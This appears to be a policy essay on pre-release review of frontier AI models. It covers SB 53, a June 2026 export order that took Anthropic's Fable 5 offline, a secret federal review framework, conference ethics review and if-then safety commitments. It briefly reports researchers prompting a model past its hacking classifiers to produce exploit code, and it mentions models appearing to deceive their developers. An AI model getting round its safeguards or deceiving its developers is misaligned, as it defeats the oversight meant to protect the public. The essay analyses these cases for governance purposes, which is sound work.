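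Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to choose safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and officials can then check the claims. The evidence would help legislators write better rules later, without committing the state now to rules that would soon be obsolete.

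A year after the law passed, though, much of this was still undecided. The report leaves open which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Its summary mentions no fine or lawsuit under the act. The report may be somewhat generous to the law, since several of its contributors have moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports. But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also write that SB 53 should not be the last word, and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The state could hardly verify companies' claims without one.

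### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that blocked dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic, US and British government testers helped probe those safeguards in the weeks before release.

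At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

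The reason seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

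On 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners" and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the partners included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

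By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic made four further commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards
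- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work on a shared voluntary standard for the industry

None of these requires Anthropic to wait for approval. The company calls some of them a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

### Was using the model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

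Lawyers have doubted both that the regulation allows such a broad order and that anything was exported. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer back, but never receives the model. The department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies had relied on this.

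Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government's best reply is that foreign companies can copy some of a model's ability by training their own models on many of its answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But the export rules have long treated finished software differently from its source code, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. The essay therefore finds the government's reading a considerable stretch.

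An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Courts may never decide whether the order was lawful, because the government lifted it a week later. Similarly, an appeals court dismissed Ron Fouchier's case because he already had his export licence. If the courts never rule, officials could use the power again without anyone knowing whether it is lawful.

### A strong reviewer without a standard

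The June order showed that the government had more power to stop a model than any of the frontier laws provides. The review also led to a new classifier, which was in place when Fable 5 returned. A defender of the order can also argue that the government treated doubt as a reason for caution, as AI companies say they do. Without its safeguards, the underlying model was better at hacking than almost any human expert, so when officials heard that somebody had got past those safeguards, it was defensible to stop access while they checked.

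However, the government had not published any standard that Fable 5 could have failed. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would halt all new releases. Its claim is self-interested but plausible, and it suggests testing whether people could already do the same thing with other models. If Anthropic's results are right, they could, so the order removed Fable 5 but left the danger in place. Officials could have run this test before sending the letter, or within a few days afterwards.

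On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what the export control order meant for the rest of the industry (Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and none was required.

The first letter became public when *Bloomberg* published it on 16 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". That doesn't tell other developers what safeguards their own models would need. The fullest public account of the review comes from Anthropic, the company under review, which reports that government testers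 found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If they did, it is even less clear why Fable 5 had to go offline.

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, one that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### A framework the public may not read

The government was already building a more regular process. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can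 work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licences or approval for new models.

A federal process now exists, but officials have not published the framework. They finished it on 1 August and briefed companies three days later. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

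Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

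The limits on employees are an advance, because most rules don't cover what a developer does with a model before release. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the limits may take effect after months of internal use.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers let anyone download them. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Lutnick could take Fable 5 offline in an evening with a letter, but he could not have done that to an open model. The practical defence of the exclusion is that many of the best open models are Chinese, and an American framework would not stop their developers from releasing them. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that found the flaws in Amazon's report. The availability of Chinese models is a reason to expect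 little from reviewing American open models, but it doesn't make the American models safer.

Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score below the threshold. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the basic definition, the list of participating companies or the number of models reviewed. A small developer that officials haven't briefed can't tell whether its next model is covered or what it would be volunteering for.

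The legal group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, citing national security among other grounds (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*), whereas even P3CO review had published criteria.

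### Which models went through review?

The clearest case came before the framework, in June, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. OpenAI's tests had put the models in its High category for hacking, below Critical, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center was reviewing them, according to Quartz (2026).

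OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned. OpenAI called the limits a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. He also wrote that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model".

Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that OpenAI and Google were already submitting models for voluntary government review by late June, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join them. No official list shows which models have gone through the framework since August, how long each review took, or whether officials asked for changes. OpenAI's account of Astra's release doesn't supply the missing information.

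This kind of process is legally voluntary, and OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary. The source who spoke to Axios also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. But the request reached OpenAI less than two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's products without notice, and a company in that position would have found it risky to refuse.

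Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the government still took the model offline three days after launch. A developer gains less from submitting a model early if the government may still take it offline after it passes the tests. A published standard would help, even if compliance stayed voluntary, because a company that met it could expect to keep its model on the market unless new evidence appeared.

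### What the proposals would change

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items already under export control. A company could then need a licence to let a foreigner use such an item over the internet. This would remove much of the legal doubt about the June order if an AI model counts as a controlled item. With that change alone, developers would still not know what makes a model too dangerous to offer or how long a review may take.

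A bipartisan draft from early June would create a federal framework for governing AI and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers could lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks, unless Congress replaced that duty. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, and Congress could include the audits that California dropped. But overriding the state laws before a replacement was working would leave mainly a voluntary process with unpublished terms.

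In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues proposed that California build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Better evaluation could let someone other than the developer judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. They also proposed that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A review trigger for such AI would have to apply before release.

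## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and where does the comparison fail?

Universities and conferences have already reviewed AI research on ethical grounds, so AI developers can draw on examples from their own field as well as from biology. Stanford University held back some grants until a board had reviewed the proposals, while the main AI conferences review papers after researchers have finished the work.

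### Reviews of AI research

Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020, modeled on an IRB, according to The Stanford Daily. Most AI research never reaches an IRB, and the new board looked for harm to society instead of harm to participants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the board, describe its first year in *ESR*. One of the university's AI institutes agreed to release no grant money until the board had finished reviewing a proposal.

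Applicants had to describe their project's risks and how they would address them. Some early applicants named a risk only to argue that it was unlikely, so the board began asking for specific safeguards. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the applicants' broad field and one from another. The board could recommend against a grant, but the institute had the final say.

The board reviewed 41 proposals that year. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them on diverse groups of learners. Another team, building a sensor to detect stress at work, promised to explain the sensor's privacy protections in all its papers, but this would do little to stop an employer from misusing the device.

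Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. That figure may be too high, because the researchers were describing their own work and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. But as with the surveillance court, the reviewers approved nearly everything and still changed some of it. It is unclear whether the board was still reviewing proposals in 2026.

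NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021 and sends papers that raise ethical concerns to separate ethics reviewers. According to NeurIPS, most of the problems reviewers found that year were not serious enough to prevent publication. The organizers conditionally accepted a few papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. The process then grew, and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*, by Chen, Mackey and Poland, reports that 396 people answered that year's call for ethics reviewers. By 2026, ethics statements, checklists and flags had become routine at the main AI conferences. But NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if their authors agree, so outsiders can't trace most of the papers it turned down.

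ICLR, a rival conference, publishes every submission with its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records to find out what happened after reviewers raised an ethical concern. Reviewers flagged 107 papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498 papers flagged in total, 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn, and the team found public resubmissions of 446 of those.

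| What changed in the new version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

The team also read 25 review histories closely. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One researcher told the team that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

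These figures don't prove that authors ignored good advice. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. The study also misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it doesn't show how often authors change their methods after purely technical criticism. Still, the most likely explanation for the low rate of change is that reviewers became involved too late and lost their influence too soon. Stanford's applicants wanted the money and had not yet started work, whereas ICLR's authors had already done their experiments and could take a rejected paper to reviewers who didn't know about the earlier complaint, much as a company can take a rejected trial to another IRB. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence.

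### What biology might teach

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with listed pathogens, as a model for licensing AI. A laboratory must register before it may hold such a pathogen, so the program covers research as well as its products. By 2016, when roughly 300 organizations were registered, the program had suspended or revoked about ten registrations, and by late 2021 it had prevented about ten experiments. This is reasonable evidence that some laboratories would otherwise have taken these risks. The more general praise for the program comes partly from three former CDC officials with experience as its inspectors, who may be inclined to think well of it.

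Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer Canada's system, which keeps a list but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with new pathogens. They suspect governments would find it harder to hire good inspectors for AI than for biology.

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) proposes adapting the DURC categories to language models and suggests that doing so would have some symbolic value. DURC seems a poor system to copy, because it relied on researchers to flag their own work for review and left no public record of what reviewers changed.

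*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists' self-policing has never been enough. Its best example is Cambridge, Massachusetts. On the evening in June 1976 when NIH announced its recombinant DNA guidelines, the city's mayor held a public hearing on whether to allow the research at all. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than NIH's, including regular inspections. Cambridge still became a center of the biotechnology industry, but Harvard and MIT kept scientists there, and an AI developer could move more easily.

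*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match. Effective controls usually focus on physical things, such as the smallpox vials that inspectors can count in two laboratories, but a trained model is a file that a thief could copy any number of times. Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain and potentially very harmful, but advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

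*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues against the comparison. Pathogens attack human bodies, which scientists understand fairly well, while AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure or political institutions. Biologists also have established safety standards and know where to report an outbreak. AI developers had neither when the essay appeared, although California and the EU now require them to report serious incidents.

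The essay's most relevant point is that biologists follow safety rules partly to avoid infecting themselves. Staff at an AI company lack this incentive, because a dangerous model threatens them no more than anyone else. But most of the essay is about how the two technologies cause harm, whereas review triggers have mostly failed because of who applied them and who could rewrite them. Those problems don't depend on whether the danger is a virus or a model.

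### The case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 on the idea that AI developers should promise in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he argued that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive may still agree on what should happen if it does. Those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, while those who never expect it would lose little beyond the cost of testing.

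In his main example, the trigger is a model that could give someone with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that determined users can't get this help and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so developers would use easier tests and act when a model came near the threshold.

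Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves. He also suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. He thought lawmakers might be able to base rules on tested commitments within about two years, but two years later, the laws in California and the EU leave developers to set their own danger thresholds.

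By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had led the policy rewrite that dropped the company's promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because admitting they had them would have forced the company to slow down or stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He credits the old policy with getting many teams to work together on the hard but achievable goal of making models resist attempts to extract help with weapons. The policy also required protecting the models against the most capable state hackers, which couldn't be done in the time available, and he thinks this requirement mainly distorted the company's judgement.

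This is unusually direct evidence about self-identification from someone who saw it at work, though it also helps to justify a decision he had pushed for. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure he describes in two ways. It removed the burdensome consequence and kept the decision for itself, but it could have kept the consequence and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would not have solved his other problem, that rivals might carry on.

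Critics replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A defender of the original idea answered that the idea had always depended on governments turning the promises into law, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

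The policy had always contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second also allowed this if a rival was on track to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause well before dropping it. Williams and Freund, like Anthropic, think it is better to abandon a promise openly than to keep a hollow one, but they worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

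Other critics think the triggers have already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people setting conditions in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. The argument relies on guesses about what people would have written, and some may have good reasons for being less alarmed now. But it identifies a kind of erosion that comparing documents would not reveal, in which people get used to each warning sign before anyone has written it down as a trigger.

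### Where AI is different

The table compares AI developers with publicly funded biology laboratories. The differences that disadvantage AI developers mostly make erosion more likely, while those that favor them help most by reducing opacity.

| Difference | Erosion | Rubber-stamping | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fund their own work | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Tests come after training | More likely | More likely | Little effect |
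| Companies compete for markets | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Policies change within months | More likely | Little effect | More likely |
| Internal use can cause harm | Little effect | More likely | More likely |
| There are few developers | Little effect | Less likely | Less likely |
| Computers log the work | Little effect | Little effect | Less likely |
| Outsiders can repeat the tests | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

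A public funder can refuse to pay for an experiment, set the wording of the trigger and demand reports. An AI developer pays for its own training runs with money from customers and from investors who profit if the work goes ahead, so its internal reviewers have no grant to withhold. Biology has the same weakness outside public funding, where CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds gaps in both regulation and visibility. Control over funding is also not enough if funders ask the wrong questions. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that grant applicants have little reason to mention possible harms when the forms ask mainly about benefits.

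Reviewers could have asked for safer ferret experiments before anyone altered a virus, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the developer has trained it. By then the developer has spent the money and knows which interpretation of the threshold would let the model pass. Unreliable tests add to the temptation to clear it. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the runs were independent, a developer that ran the test three times and relied on the most reassuring result would clear the model 49% of the time. One advantage of testing after training is that officials can argue about a result instead of guessing what an experiment might produce, as P3CO staff had to.

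Scientists also race one another, but a laboratory that waits mainly loses credit for a discovery, while a company may lose customers and investors. That gives the company more reason to loosen its rules or approve a model despite doubts about it. Scientists have to publish their methods to get credit, whereas a company can profit from a method without describing it. Companies like to advertise what their models can do, so they are more likely to be secretive about their methods and safeguards than about most abilities.

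Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Frequent revision gives a developer more chances to weaken a trigger, and outsiders have to keep comparing versions. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, if the company had a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 rewrite replaced this threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and dropped the obligation. Slow revision also causes problems, as NIH found with its first recombinant DNA guidelines, and Karnofsky argues that rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out not to help.

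A virus can escape before anyone publishes a paper about it, which is why the select agent rules apply as soon as a laboratory holds the virus. Rules that begin when a company releases a model don't cover the equivalent stage, when the company has the model but hasn't released it. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models only when the company decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Customers and independent researchers aren't using these internal models, so outsiders are unlikely to notice if that decision is wrong. The people reviewing a model may also work alongside colleagues who want to use it.

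The small number of developers is an advantage. A team that carried out as many inspections as the select agent program did in 2024 could visit each of the twelve companies in METR's survey more than once a month. This advantage may not last. In a Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky expects any given level of AI ability to become cheaper to build, which would bring in more developers.

AI work also leaves better records than laboratory work. NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks and never received them, but a developer's computers can automatically record when training ended and what the model did next. Those records could establish whether the developer waited for review. Outsiders can use them only if the developer shares them, and they can have gaps, as OpenAI's monitoring did.

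Another laboratory would have to make the virus again to repeat the bird flu experiments. An outside evaluator, by contrast, can run the same test on the same AI model many times, and can run it on later models to see whether a threshold has moved. Anthropic did something similar when it ran Amazon's test of Fable 5 on other models. Such tests can still miss abilities that better prompts would reveal, or overstate a model's ability if it has memorized the answers. Outsiders also need access, which varies by developer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that companies often decide what outside evaluators may test, so a developer can keep evaluators from running the tests its model is most likely to fail.
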